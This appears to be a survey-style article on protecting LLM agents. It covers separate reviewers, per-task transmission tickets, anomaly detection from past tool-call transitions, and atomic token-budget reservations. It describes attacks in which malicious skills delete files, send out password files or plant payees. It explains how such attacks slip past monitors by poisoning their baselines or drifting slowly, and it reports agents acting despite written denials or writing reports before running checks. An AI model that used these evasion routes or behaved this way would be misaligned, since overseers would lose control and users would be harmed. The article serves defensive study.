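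The monitor therefore has to check the original request or another trusted source of permission. If the request says "preserve the source files", permitted and forbidden cases no longer look the same, so the bound no longer applies. Trident applies a similar principle to files. At the start of a task, it treats as untrusted anything an earlier agent task wrote.

The bound does not predict how often attacks will succeed, and Dong and colleagues did not measure the distance in real runs. They did test how much agents rely on the recorded approval. When they changed the record's status to "unauthorized" but left the later skill's instructions alone, attack success on GPT-5.4 fell from 84.3% to 27.0%. The agent still went ahead despite a written denial in more than a quarter of attempts.

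A record of finished work also cannot show that more work is needed. In a simple version of Dong and colleagues' model, each pass through a workflow uses b tokens, and the agent starts another pass with probability p. The expected total is b / (1 − p), which is 10b at p = 0.9 and 5b at p = 0.8. A monitor that stops even some unneeded returns to the first stage can therefore save many tokens.

### Asking the agent to check for itself

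The simplest way to apply this lesson is to remind the agent to consult the user's request. Dong and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4. After each skill finished, their software listed the changed files and instructed the agent to treat them as untrusted. The agent had to check their contents against the request and independent information before acting on them.

The defence reduced unwanted actions from 84.3% of attempts to 59.1%, so most attacks still succeeded. It also made the agent worse at ordinary work. On 72 tasks with no attack, the agent's work passed 56.3% of automatic checks, down from 86.7% without the defence.

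The results for individual types of attack are no more encouraging. Deletions fell only from 84.0% to 76.0%. Attacks that write false content into the output fell the most, from 90.3% to 41.9%, but the task score in those runs also fell, from 89.6% to 44.2%. Dong and colleagues did not adapt the attacks to the new prompt, so an attacker who does might succeed more often.

This does not contradict the bound. The agent had access to the original request, but access does not guarantee that a model will use the information well. The prompt made every file from every skill suspect, including files that legitimate workflows depend on, and the deletion went ahead without an independent check.

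### Putting the check outside the agent

When an agent opens a file in a later session, SkillRelayGuard, the defence from Liao and colleagues, tells it which task and skills produced the file, and that the file's contents cannot grant permission. Before certain operations, such as submitting a document, a separate language model compares the exact operation with the current request and the original materials. It then advises the agent, which can change the operation, drop it or go ahead. If the agent changes the operation, the new version needs another review.

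Liao and colleagues tested this with three agents on 270 attacks that pass through files from one session to the next. Attack success fell from 69.5% to 10.9%, and the share of runs that completed the user's task rose from 79.6% to 87.5%. In one case, the agent had copied into release notes a false claim that no validation issues remained. After the reviewer advised against submission, the agent reread the original records and corrected the notes, which made them safer and more accurate. All of these runs contained attacks, so they do not show how much the reviewer hinders work when there is no attack.

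Liao and colleagues also tested the two parts separately with GPT-5.3-Codex:

| Set-up | Attack success | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77.4% | 85.6% |
| Information about the file only | 73.3% | 93.3% |
| Separate reviewer only | 25.9% | 95.2% |
| Both | 17.4% | 90.4% |

As with Dong and colleagues' prompt, telling the agent that a file is untrustworthy achieved little by itself. The reviewer provided most of the protection. But the agent makes the final decision, so the protection depends on whether it follows the reviewer's advice. With the full defence, 17.4% of attacks still succeeded on Codex and 1.5% on Claude Code. The defence used 4.3% of all tokens but 40.2% of the running time, about 92 seconds per case.

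*RUNTIMETICKETS* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) takes the final decision away from the agent. Its example is a skill that drafts a report and emails it to the recipient named in the task. A malicious version also emails a file of passwords to the same recipient, so a list of approved addresses would let both messages through.

RuntimeTickets instead creates a "ticket" for each combination of task and skill. The operator first states who should receive the result, what form it should take and how much the agent may send. A language model turns this into specific conditions before the run, and can only tighten the operator's existing permissions. A program with no language model in it then checks every outgoing transmission. For a transmission e, it requires all of the following:

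- recipient(e) is the task's recipient.
- object(e) passes a test for the expected type of result.
- amount already sent + amount(e) ≤ the task's limit.

The password file fails the test for a report. If the report has already been sent and the limit is one transmission, the password file also fails the third condition. Text in the skill may influence the model that proposes the ticket, but it cannot change the ticket during the run.

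Gao and colleagues tested this with two agent frameworks and two models. In runs with a malicious skill, the attacker's transmission got through 27.5% of the time without a defence, 15.8% with a fixed list of approved recipients, and 0% with RuntimeTickets. RuntimeTickets blocked no benign runs, and agents delivered the correct result in 68.4% of them, about the same as the 66.7% without a defence.

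These results are impressive but narrow. They cover only network transmissions, so the gate would not stop the agent from deleting a local file. The legitimate deliveries were also unencrypted, so the gate could inspect them. It holds back anything it cannot read, so encrypted deliveries would need some other means of inspection. Every test task also specified an exact recipient, format and limit. If a user said only "take care of what the email asks for", someone would have to work these out before the run.

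An operator can also combine policies across a session without interpreting the request. Suppose a payroll tool may handle confidential data and a publishing tool may handle only public data. Each is acceptable alone, but an agent using both could publish salaries. The harness can apply the strictest requirements of all the tools in use, so adding a tool never loosens the policy. It can refuse the combination at the start, or track the most sensitive data the agent has read and end the session before a call that would expose it.

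This catches dangerous combinations that separate checks on each tool would permit, but it also blocks useful ones. An agent that has read the payroll could no longer publish an unrelated announcement in the same session. The combined policy also doesn't depend on what the user wanted, so if every tool in the session may delete files, the agent could delete the source file that the user asked it to preserve.

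## Learning normal transitions from past runs

Written rules and task policies require a person or a model to decide in advance what the agent may do. An operator with a few hundred recorded runs can instead treat them as a sample of normal behaviour and flag departures from them, without having to describe the attack beforehand. This method assumes that a harmful run looks different from the recorded ones, which is not always true.

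*A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) applied this idea to system calls, a program's requests to the operating system. The researchers slid a short window along the calls of sendmail, a Unix mail program, and listed which calls followed which at each distance within the window. The 112 test messages produced over 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls, the list had only about 1,500 distinct entries. The test messages then produced no mismatches with the list, while successful attacks on sendmail produced mismatches in 0.3% to 4.2% of comparisons.

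The method ignored the calls' arguments. Forrest and colleagues also expected it to miss an intruder using someone else's account, because the programs would behave normally. Similarly, an agent following instructions in a planted email can make a sequence of tool calls that looks normal.

A program's code is fixed, so its system calls tend to come in regular sequences. An agent chooses each call afresh, but its calls are fairly regular too. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) found that knowing the previous step removed between 51% and 68% of the uncertainty about the next one in three sets of agent runs.

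### Counting transitions and scoring surprise

The simplest model is a table of counts. Let C(a, b) be the number of times tool b followed tool a in the recorded runs, C(a) the number of recorded steps from a to any tool, and K the number of tools. The estimated probability that b comes next is

P(b | a) = (C(a, b) + 1) / (C(a) + K)

The 1 in the numerator is add-one smoothing. Without it, a move that never appears in the recorded runs would have probability zero. The surprise of a move, in bits, is −log₂ P(b | a), so each extra bit means the move is half as likely.

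Suppose an agent has ten tools, and the log contains 300 steps from web search:

| Next tool | Times seen | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a page | 240 | 241/310, or 77.7% | 0.36 bits |
| Search again | 15 | 16/310, or 5.2% | 4.3 bits |
| Send an email | 0 | 1/310, or 0.3% | 8.3 bits |

The score also depends on how much data the log has for the preceding tool. If the log contains only five moves from another tool, a never-seen move from that tool has probability 1/15 and scores 3.9 bits. An alarm threshold of 5 bits would flag the email after a web search but could not flag any move from the rarely used tool.

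A monitor can score a whole run by its average or maximum surprise. A run with 19 moves at 0.36 bits and one at 8.3 bits averages only 0.76 bits, so the one unusual move is easy to miss in the average. The maximum is better for catching a single strange move, while the average is better for catching a run that is slightly strange throughout.

### Why rare does not mean unexplained

If a user asks the agent to look up a museum's opening hours and email them to a friend, the request explains the move from web search to email. The move still scores 8.3 bits because nobody made a similar request in the recorded runs.

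Missing an attack is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. The counting model gives the honest and attacked banking runs the same scores. If the assistant pays invoices every day, those scores are low, so the fraudulent payment looks routine.

New behaviour is also common in ordinary work. In one of Cho and colleagues' datasets, 82% of the 2,000 runs of the programming agent SWE-agent followed a path that no other run took, so an alarm for every new path would fire on most runs. Individual transitions repeat far more often than whole paths, so they are more useful to count. Even so, a high score is only a reason to check the step against the user's request.

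### Finite-state machines from recorded runs

Cho and colleagues turn recorded runs into a finite-state machine, a map of states and the transitions allowed between them. They first reduce each message to a label, such as the tool's name. They then combine the runs into a tree, in which runs with the same beginning share a branch, and merge all the points the agent reached by the same kind of step. Finally, they drop any transition that occurs only once, unless it is the only way out of its state.

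The resulting machine has one state per label plus a starting state. Across twelve public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states. Their next-step predictions matched those of a simple counting table to within 0.0009 bits, so the machine is essentially the counting model expressed as a state machine. Replaying a run through it takes about 0.01 milliseconds.

The machine rejects nearly all shuffled runs, but that check alone can't tell failing runs from successful ones. Cho and colleagues measure this with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random failing run above a random successful one. Ranking runs by the share of steps the machine accepts gave an AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance. Failing agents mostly make the same moves as successful ones, but in different proportions.

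Cho and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on surprise scores, state visit frequencies, error rates and message lengths. Its AUROC on new runs ranged from 0.70 to 0.94. Training required runs labeled as successes or failures, so a log of normal runs would not be enough. Most of the labels record whether the task succeeded, not whether a step was explained. The exception is ATBench, a benchmark of safe and unsafe runs, where the AUROC was 0.89.

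The results for stopping runs early are weaker. A monitor that looked for agents cycling through the same few states fired about a third of the way through SWE-agent runs, and 85.9% of the runs it flagged failed. However, 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagging runs at random would have been right almost as often.

### Estimating the chance of an unsafe state

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) is designed to raise an alarm before the agent does anything unsafe. An expert first writes true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is a state, and the expert marks some states as unsafe. ProbGuard counts transitions between states in recorded runs and smooths the counts, but only for transitions that are possible in the domain. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on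 the current one.

Here is how such a chain could work for an office agent. Suppose that after the agent reads a confidential file, it emails an outsider 10% of the time, reads another confidential file 30% of the time, and finishes safely 60% of the time. Let u be the chance that it ever emails an outsider. Then

u = 0.1 + 0.3u

which gives u = 1/7, or about 0.14. The chance of staying safe is 0.86. If the operator requires at least 0.9, the monitor intervenes as soon as the agent reads the file. But six out of seven of those runs would have ended safely, so even a perfectly accurate chain produces many false alarms at this setting.

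Wang, Wei and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household robots that used GPT-4o-mini, learning each task's chain from 30 runs. The monitor either stopped the robot or warned it and let it continue:

| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
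| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

At the strictest setting, stopping the robot prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour but also most of the useful work. Warnings allowed much more of the work but depended on the robot acting on them.

A threshold that suits one domain may be useless in another. In a driving simulator, a threshold that required a probability of at least 0.3 caused no false alarms on safe drives, while 0.5 flagged 75% of them and 0.7 flagged all of them. Thirty runs are too few for the statistical guarantee that Wang, Wei and colleagues derive, which needs between 530 and about 100,000 runs for the household tasks.

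ProbGuard depends heavily on the expert's statements. Cho and colleagues had no such statements when they ran it on five of their datasets, so they used the step labels as states. Its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.72, compared with 0.70 to 0.94 for their own method. In the banking example, the two runs would be in the same state unless a statement recorded whether the payee was known.

### Patterns of calls and the conditions for them

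*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns both the usual order of tool calls and the circumstances in which each sequence makes sense. One of its test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the patient's symptoms, finds suitable departments and fetches a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact them in either order.

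TraceAegis arranges tools in levels according to the order of past calls, putting tools that appear in either order on the same level. It then splits each run into short units. For example, one patient's run becomes a unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry. A language model summarises when each unit normally occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unfamiliar unit, or a familiar one under the wrong conditions, such as foot pain leading to the ear, nose and throat department.

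This approach comes closer to checking whether a transition is explained, because the verdict depends on the patient's symptoms as well as the order of calls. However, it still compares transitions with past behaviour, so it could flag an unusual but sensible referral.

To test TraceAegis, Liu and colleagues created 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each of two agents, one for hospital referrals and one for company purchasing. F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 on referrals and from 0.74 to 0.94 on purchasing, depending on the language model behind TraceAegis. The published precision and accuracy imply that TraceAegis flagged about 3% of normal referral runs with DeepSeek-V3 and about 36% with the much smaller Gemma-3-27B.

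Splitting runs into units made a large difference. With GPT-OSS-120B on referrals, removing the levels lowered F1 from 0.95 to 0.50, while removing the conditions instead lowered it to 0.89.

TraceAegis also caught 132 of 140 abnormal sequences that a technology company's security testers had planted in an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one, the agent wrote its report before running the checks the report was supposed to describe. Liu and colleagues give no false alarm rate for this test.

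### A neural network that compares the run with the task

Advani (2026), in *Trajectory Guard*, trained a small neural network on 5,752 good runs. One part of the network turns the user's task into a list of numbers, and another reads the steps in order and compresses them into a list of the same length. Training brings the lists for a task and its own run closer together and pushes apart the lists for mismatched pairs. The network also has to reconstruct the steps from the compressed list, so that it learns which sequences are plausible. The training objective is

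total loss = matching loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

In a validation test, combining matching and reconstruction gave an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.82 for matching alone and 0.75 for reconstruction alone. On the final test, F1 was 0.88 on one set of runs and 0.94 on the other. A check took 32 milliseconds on a graphics processor, while the language models that Advani tried as judges took over half a second.

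GPT-5 created the abnormal runs in these tests by inserting one to three wrong steps, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a phone-contract task. An attacker would probably choose steps that fit the task better. Advani also tested the network on two outside collections, where it flagged 86% of 3,802 attacked runs and 92% of 184 failed runs. Neither collection included normal runs, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

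F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more. The compressed list has a fixed size, so it loses more detail as the run grows, which is a drawback for agents that make dozens of calls.

### Reading what the calls contain

Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much a detector gains from the content of tool calls. The main test used 605 normal and 3,797 attacked sessions from RAS-Eval, a security benchmark in which attackers change the tools' arguments, their results or both. A neural network reached an AUROC of 0.64 with only the tool names, result lengths and a short code for the arguments, and the same type of network reached 0.92 with numerical representations of the text in the arguments and results.

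XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, did even better with the same text. Its AUROC was 0.975, and it caught 92.7% of attacks while flagging 7.1% of normal sessions. On ATBench, where runs are shorter and attacks subtler, no method that Zavrak tried exceeded an AUROC of 0.79.

These results came from training on labelled attacks. All the RAS-Eval attacks targeted a single model, while the normal sessions came from eight, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise that model's writing style.

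Zavrak found that such tests can also mislead when the same tasks appear in training and testing. With this overlap, the AUROC of a detector without access to content rose from 0.64 to 0.90 because it had learned which tools went with which task, which was little help on new tasks.

Access to content does not solve the problem in the banking example either. In one test, the neural network caught 87% of attacks that changed both arguments and results, but only 37% of those that changed arguments alone. Replacing one account number with another barely changes the text's numerical representation. The detector also evaluates a session only after it ends, which is too late to hold a payment.

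### Choosing what to compare

Counting where an argument value came from is more useful than counting the exact value, because normal runs often include account numbers and file names that haven't appeared before. The log can record "payment to a payee from the bank's records" and "payment to a payee from an email" as different steps. If all 300 recorded payments were of the first type, a payment to an account planted in an email would stand out even though it used the same tools.

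How surprising a transition looks also depends on which runs form the baseline. Suppose the log contains 150 transitions from web search in newsletter tasks, 60 of them to email, and another 150 in research tasks, none of them to email. With ten tools, a table that pools both kinds of task gives the move to email a surprise of 2.3 bits, while a separate table for research gives it 7.3 bits. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes a separate baseline for each class of scenario, built from repeated runs because agents vary even on identical tasks.

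Security teams often keep a separate baseline for each user or service. The system in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) flags a service's first contact with a destination, even if other services contact it every day. A single baseline suits an agent with one narrow job, but a general assistant needs a separate one for each type of task. The monitor should take the task type from the user's request, because an attacker who can influence the task type can choose a more permissive baseline.

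Splitting the data into more tables leaves less in each one, and so does using a longer history of calls. With ten tools, there are ten possible previous calls but 1,000 possible sequences of three calls. For SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues estimate that uncertainty about the next step is 2.16 bits with no history, 1.06 bits given the previous step, 0.80 given the previous two and 0.79 given the previous three. Using two steps instead of one in their anomaly features slightly reduced the average AUROC.

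Using only the previous step is therefore a sensible default when counting transitions, but it leaves out an approval that came ten steps earlier. The monitor can add such facts to the current state, as ProbGuard does with true-or-false statements, without counting every possible ten-step history.

### Tools, skills and models without a history

Smoothing works badly for new tools. If an agent has ten tools and one has no recorded steps, smoothing gives every move from that tool a probability of 1/10, which scores 3.3 bits. A never-seen move from web search, which has recorded steps, scores 8.3 bits, so the monitor is less likely to flag moves from the new tool. The monitor should report "no history" as a separate result so the operator can require approval for risky calls until enough runs accumulate.

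How many runs are enough depends on how rare the normal transitions are. Cho and colleagues give a bound for independent runs. If there are r normal transitions and each appears in at least a share p of runs, then

N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

runs are enough to observe all of them at least once with probability 1 − δ. For 51 transitions that each appear in at least 1% of runs, a 95% chance requires about 693 runs. If the rarest transition appears in only one run in a thousand, the number rises to about 6,930.

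An operator can get some of these runs before deployment by testing the agent. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour both by deliberately exercising a program's functions and by recording real use. Deliberate tests may leave out things that real users do.

Another approach is to judge a new tool by the history of similar tools. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) sorts steps into four types: exploring, planning, executing and verifying. If an unknown tool's parameters suggest that it reads something, its calls count as exploration. Otherwise, they usually count as execution. A monitor can then use that type's counts for the new tool. Training can also expose a detector to unfamiliar tools. For one version of its detector, *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) replaced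 20% of the tools in the training runs with an "unknown" marker.

*MCPShield* (2026) is more lenient. It uses a language model to compare a tool server's recent behaviour with its earlier behaviour, and treats new tools as harmless unless they contradict the server's stated purpose or do something risky. This avoids an alarm at every update, but is a poor default for a new tool that can send money.

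An existing skill's history can also become outdated. Jiang and colleagues point out that a skill may start to fail because a tool or data format has changed, even if nobody has edited the skill. The log should therefore record tool versions as well as the skill version. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and policies because the law may require a company to show whether its system has changed substantially.

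Some of the old baseline is still useful after a model update. Cho and colleagues compared four 2025 models on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench. A single machine built from all four models' runs accepted every step each model took. But a failure detector trained on one model's runs had an average AUROC of 0.88 on that model and 0.79 on the others. The operator can probably keep the map of transitions but should recalculate the probabilities and thresholds.

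### Contaminated runs and slow drift

If the recorded runs include an undetected attack, the model learns the attack as normal behaviour. Suppose an attacker caused 30 moves from web search to email, on top of the 300 legitimate steps. The probability of the move rises from 1/310 to 31/340, and its surprise falls from 8.3 bits to 3.5, which is below the 4.4 bits for a legitimate second search in the same log.

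Methods that only record whether something has happened before are more fragile, because one attacked run is enough to make its transitions permanently acceptable. Cho and colleagues' rule of dropping transitions that occur only once offers some protection, but an attacker can evade it by succeeding twice, and it discards rare legitimate transitions. In TraceAegis, new runs can add relations between tools but never remove them, so an operator who discovers an attack in the training data has to delete that run and rebuild the model, which requires keeping the original runs.

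Checking the training runs against written rules before the monitor learns from them would remove some attacks. The operator should also keep flagged runs out of the baseline until someone has reviewed them. Otherwise, a monitor that updates itself will gradually start classifying the transitions it keeps flagging as normal.

Slow drift is a similar problem, but there is no single bad run to delete. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) simulates an agent whose tool use gradually shifts while every step obeys the rules. At the start, 75% of its calls go to safe tools, 20% to borderline tools and 5% to risky ones. By the end, the shares are 15%, 75% and 10%.

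A common measure of such a change is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two mixes of tools P and Q with average M, it is

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where the sums run over the types of tool. It is 0 if the mixes are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Between the start and end of this simulation, it comes to 0.29.

If the shift takes 250 steps and the monitor compares each block of 30 steps with the block before it, the expected share of safe calls falls by only about 7 percentage points between blocks. That is roughly two calls in thirty, which could easily be chance. The divergence between the first two mixes is about 0.005. A monitor that compares the agent only with its recent past can therefore miss a change that is obvious against a fixed baseline.

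An agent's behaviour also changes for legitimate reasons, such as new customers or a new tool, so a fixed baseline eventually goes out of date. The operator can compare recent behaviour with both the previous week and the last reviewed baseline, and replace the baseline only after someone has looked at what changed.

There is little evidence about how quickly deployed agents drift. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) cites a simulation of 847 workflows in which drift began after a median of 73 interactions. Because that number comes from a simulation, it is no guide to how often an operator should review a real agent.

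### What learned models and written rules each catch

A model learned from past transitions can flag a problem that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as the agent reporting on its checks before running them. It might also catch the calendar and spam-filter changes that Kekatos and colleagues' generic rules missed, if such changes were rare in the agent's normal work.

Rules work better when harmful and harmless steps look alike, or when a harmful practice has become common. The table assumes a learned model that uses only tool names and the previous call:

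| Situation | Learned model | Written rule |
|---|---|---|
| A payment to a planted account, after the usual calls | Misses it | Catches it if payees must come from account records |
| A report before the checks it describes | Catches it if past runs always checked first | Catches it only if someone wrote down the order |
| An unusual email that the user asked for | Flags it | Allows it if the rule accepts the user's request |
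| A daily habit of deleting files without approval | Misses it | Catches it |
| A risky call to a tool installed this morning | Has no history to judge it by | Catches it if the operator has assigned the tool a class |

A learned score and written rules work well together if the score can add a check but never remove one. An unexpected switch to email can trigger a comparison with the user's request, while a payment to an unknown payee needs approval even if the agent makes such payments every day. When reviewers keep finding the same real problem behind the learned model's alarms, they can write a rule for it so that the monitor can still catch the problem if it becomes common.

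## Enforcing a budget before each call

A run can consist entirely of familiar, permitted steps and still cost far too much. A budget caps the total cost regardless of which steps the agent takes. It limits the damage from the token-inflating attacks described earlier, and from agents that overspend without any attacker involved.

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from public GitHub issues about 21 agent frameworks and related projects. In the most expensive case, a user reported about $2,150 in unintended charges. Another user spent $235 in four days when the programming agent Claude Code got stuck in a loop of condensing its own conversation history. One framework sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call to a second model observing the agent. A monitor's own language model calls should therefore count towards the budget too.

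These cases show that overspending recurs in independently developed software, but not how common it is, because Khan kept only projects that offered a budget setting or had an issue about runaway costs, then searched them for terms such as "infinite loop". The cases also include no closed products such as Cursor. Khan found similar reports in 12 of 20 popular projects chosen without those search terms, though only one person classified the reports.

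Khan sorted the confirmed cases by cause, together with 47 feature requests, borderline cases and gaps that maintainers had acknowledged. Of these 110 entries, 27 involved retry loops, 12 involved frameworks with no working overall budget, and 11 involved several agents spending at once. Two people sorted the entries separately and agreed only moderately, so these counts are rough.

*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) recounts a much larger loss, described in *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security consultants. A financial-services company used an agent to reconcile its accounting ledger. The agent encountered a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record, made over 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, and ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges. It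 could also write to the company's billing databases, and the loop disrupted live transactions. A spending cap would have shortened the disruption but might not have prevented it.

On average, the agent spent about $3.33 per call and made more than four calls a second. At that rate, a $100 cap checked before each call would have stopped it after 30 calls, or about seven seconds.

### Alerts, late stops and reservations

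An alert notifies someone that spending has reached a threshold, but the run continues. With a stop after crossing, the harness refuses further calls once recorded spending reaches the cap. With a reservation, the harness sets aside the most the next call could cost and refuses the call if the budget can't cover it.

Suppose the cap is $1.00, the agent has spent $0.95, and its next call will cost $0.24:

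| Control | What happens | Spent after this call |
|---|---|---|
| Alert at $0.80 | Someone already has a message, and the call runs | $1.19, with more calls to follow |
| Stop after crossing | The call runs because spending is below $1.00, and later calls fail | $1.19 |
| Reservation | The harness refuses the call | $0.95 |

When calls run one at a time, stopping an agent after it exceeds its budget limits the overshoot to at most one call, but that call can be expensive. At $3 per million input tokens, the 2-million-token call above would cost $6.

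Late cost data makes the overshoot worse. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, can automatically restrict an account that exceeds its budget, but only after AWS refreshes its budget data. InfoQ (2026) reports one practitioner's estimate that someone with a stolen key could run up a $14,000 bill in the hours before that refresh. AWS logs a model call within minutes, but the cost appears in the billing data about a day later.

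Khan compared reservations with five existing controls on an agent stuck in a retry loop, with a cap of $0.02. Three were step limits in the frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. The other two, a cost-tracking function and the LiteLLM gateway, checked spending after each call. All five let the agent exceed the cap in 30 of 30 runs, and Khan's reservation library never did. The model's randomness setting was zero, so the 30 runs were nearly identical and amount to little more than one observation. The library also stayed within the cap in a further 160 runs at four randomness settings, which is better evidence.

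Step limits controlled spending poorly because steps vary in price. In another test, spending under step limits reached 1,395% of the cap. On single-agent runs, a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates worked as well as Khan's library, so the benefit comes from reserving the estimated cost before the call and doesn't require special software.

### Reserving, calling and settling

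Let I be the estimated number of input tokens, M the maximum number of output tokens, and p_in and p_out the prices per token. The reservation for a call is

r = p_in × I + p_out × M

The harness keeps two totals for a budget B. S is the cost of finished calls, and R is the sum of reservations for calls still in progress. For each call, the harness does the following:

1. It estimates r.
2. It checks whether S + R + r ≤ B. If so, it adds r to R, and otherwise it refuses the call. The check and the addition must be atomic, meaning that no other call can change the totals between them.
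3. It sends the request with M as the output limit.
4. It reads the token counts in the response and works out the actual cost c.
5. It subtracts r from R and adds c to S, which returns the unused r − c to the budget.

At illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a call with 40,000 input tokens and a limit of 8,000 output tokens needs a reservation of $0.12 + $0.12 = $0.24. If the model writes only 2,000 tokens, the call costs $0.15 and the remaining $0.09 returns to the budget.

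This procedure keeps S + R at or below B. Step 2 adds a reservation only if it fits, and step 5 replaces r with a cost that is no larger. Calls in progress can cost at most R, so total spending stays within the budget even if every call reaches its maximum.

Because the harness reserves the maximum for each call, it sometimes blocks a call that would have fit within the budget. The guarantee holds only if the estimate covers the input, the provider respects the output limit and reports usage correctly, prices stay the same, and every call goes through the harness.

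The same procedure works for other paid tools. A search with a fixed price needs no estimate. A tool that starts a cloud server is harder to budget for, because the server keeps costing money after the call returns. The harness can reserve the cost of the longest permitted running time, provided something reliably shuts the server down when that time is up.

### Child agents that share a balance

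An agent may delegate parts of a task to child agents that run at the same time. Suppose $0.30 remains of a $1.00 cap, and two children are each about to make the $0.24 call above.

| Event | Without synchronisation | With atomic reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Child A checks the balance | $0.30 free, so it may call | Reserves $0.24, leaving $0.06 |
| Child B checks the balance | $0.30 free, so it may call | Needs $0.24, so the harness refuses |
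| Most that the total can reach | $1.18 | $0.94 |

Each unsynchronised check is correct when it happens, but neither includes the other child's call. The overshoot grows with the number of children. Ten children that checked at the same moment could take the total to $3.10.

Khan reproduced this failure with three child agents and real model calls. Each call reserved $0.00031 and cost $0.00023. Every version in the table ran 30 times.

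| Version | Cap | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter, no lock | $0.00060 | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter, with a lock | $0.00060 | 1 of 3 | $0.00023 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split between children | $0.00060 | 0 of 3 | $0 | 0 of 30 |
| Budget split between children | $0.00100 | 3 of 3 | $0.00069 | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one child at a time check and change the balance. The harness releases the lock before the model call starts, so the calls can still overlap. Khan wrote the faulty version to match a pattern in the catalogue, so the 30 overshoots show how the fault works but don't measure how often it occurs in real software. The unlocked counter would have passed a test with a cap of $0.00069 or more, because all three calls would have fitted within the cap.

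The locked counter allowed only one call, although two would have cost just $0.00046. Once the first call settled, $0.00037 was free, enough for another reservation. When a call doesn't fit only because of outstanding reservations, the harness can make it wait instead of refusing it. In the $1.00 example, waiting would not be enough if child A's call cost $0.15, because only $0.15 would be left and child B would still need $0.24. Lowering child B's output limit from 8,000 tokens to 2,000 would reduce its reservation to $0.15, which would just fit.

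Splitting the budget gives each child its own spending limit instead of a shared balance. But the portions can be too small to use. If $0.30 is split equally between two children, neither can make a $0.24 call. A shared balance uses the money better but may distribute it unevenly. When Khan ran four child agents on a shared budget of $0.05, they got 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls, in the order they asked.

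Whichever method the operator chooses, a child agent's budget has to come out of its parent's. If a framework gives every new agent a fresh $1.00, an agent can multiply its budget by delegating.

Khan's library is written in Rust, whose compiler can reject code that copies a value or uses it after giving it away. A programmer who tries to give two children the same budget gets an error before the program runs. A properly locked counter in Python enforces the cap just as well, but the programmer has to remember to add the lock.

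A lock inside one program doesn't help when agents run on several machines. The balance then has to be in a shared database that can check and update it in a single operation. Khan outlines such a service but has not built it. The service also needs a way to handle a machine that crashes between reserving and settling. Releasing the machine's reservation immediately would be risky, because the provider may already have charged for the call.

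### Estimating the cost of a call

A low estimate can let spending exceed the cap, while a high one blocks calls that would have fitted. Khan compared three ways to make the estimate:

| Method | Reserved relative to actual cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Count the bytes of the request and apply a safety margin | 6.20 times on average, 2.51 times at the median | Negligible |
| Adaptive version of the byte count | 2.11 times at the median | Negligible |
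| Count the tokens directly | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.94 to 1.75 seconds |

Khan says the default byte count reserves 4 to 6 times the actual cost. The median is lower, so some calls reserve far more than most.

Counting bytes is fast, and ordinary English text has several bytes per token, so the byte count is usually higher than the number of tokens. The byte count can still be too low, because a provider may expand tool descriptions or add text. For requests to Anthropic's models with nested tool definitions, the actual token count was up to 1.88 times the estimate. Khan therefore doubles the estimate. An attacker who knows this margin might be able to write input that exceeds it.

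The main drawback of a high estimate is lost work. In one test, Khan gave an agent 40 small tasks and a budget of $0.05. The harness allowed 22 calls and refused 18, although the agent had spent only $0.0404. Each call cost about $0.0018, but the harness reserved 5.64 times as much, or roughly $0.010, which was more than the $0.0096 left. High estimates also limit how many calls can run at once. A $1.00 budget covers 20 simultaneous calls that cost $0.05 each, but only three if the harness reserves $0.30 for each.

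At very small budgets, the harness may refuse every call, in which case the cap holds because the agents do nothing. This happened in some of Khan's runs that stayed within budget, including at the $0.00060 split budget above.

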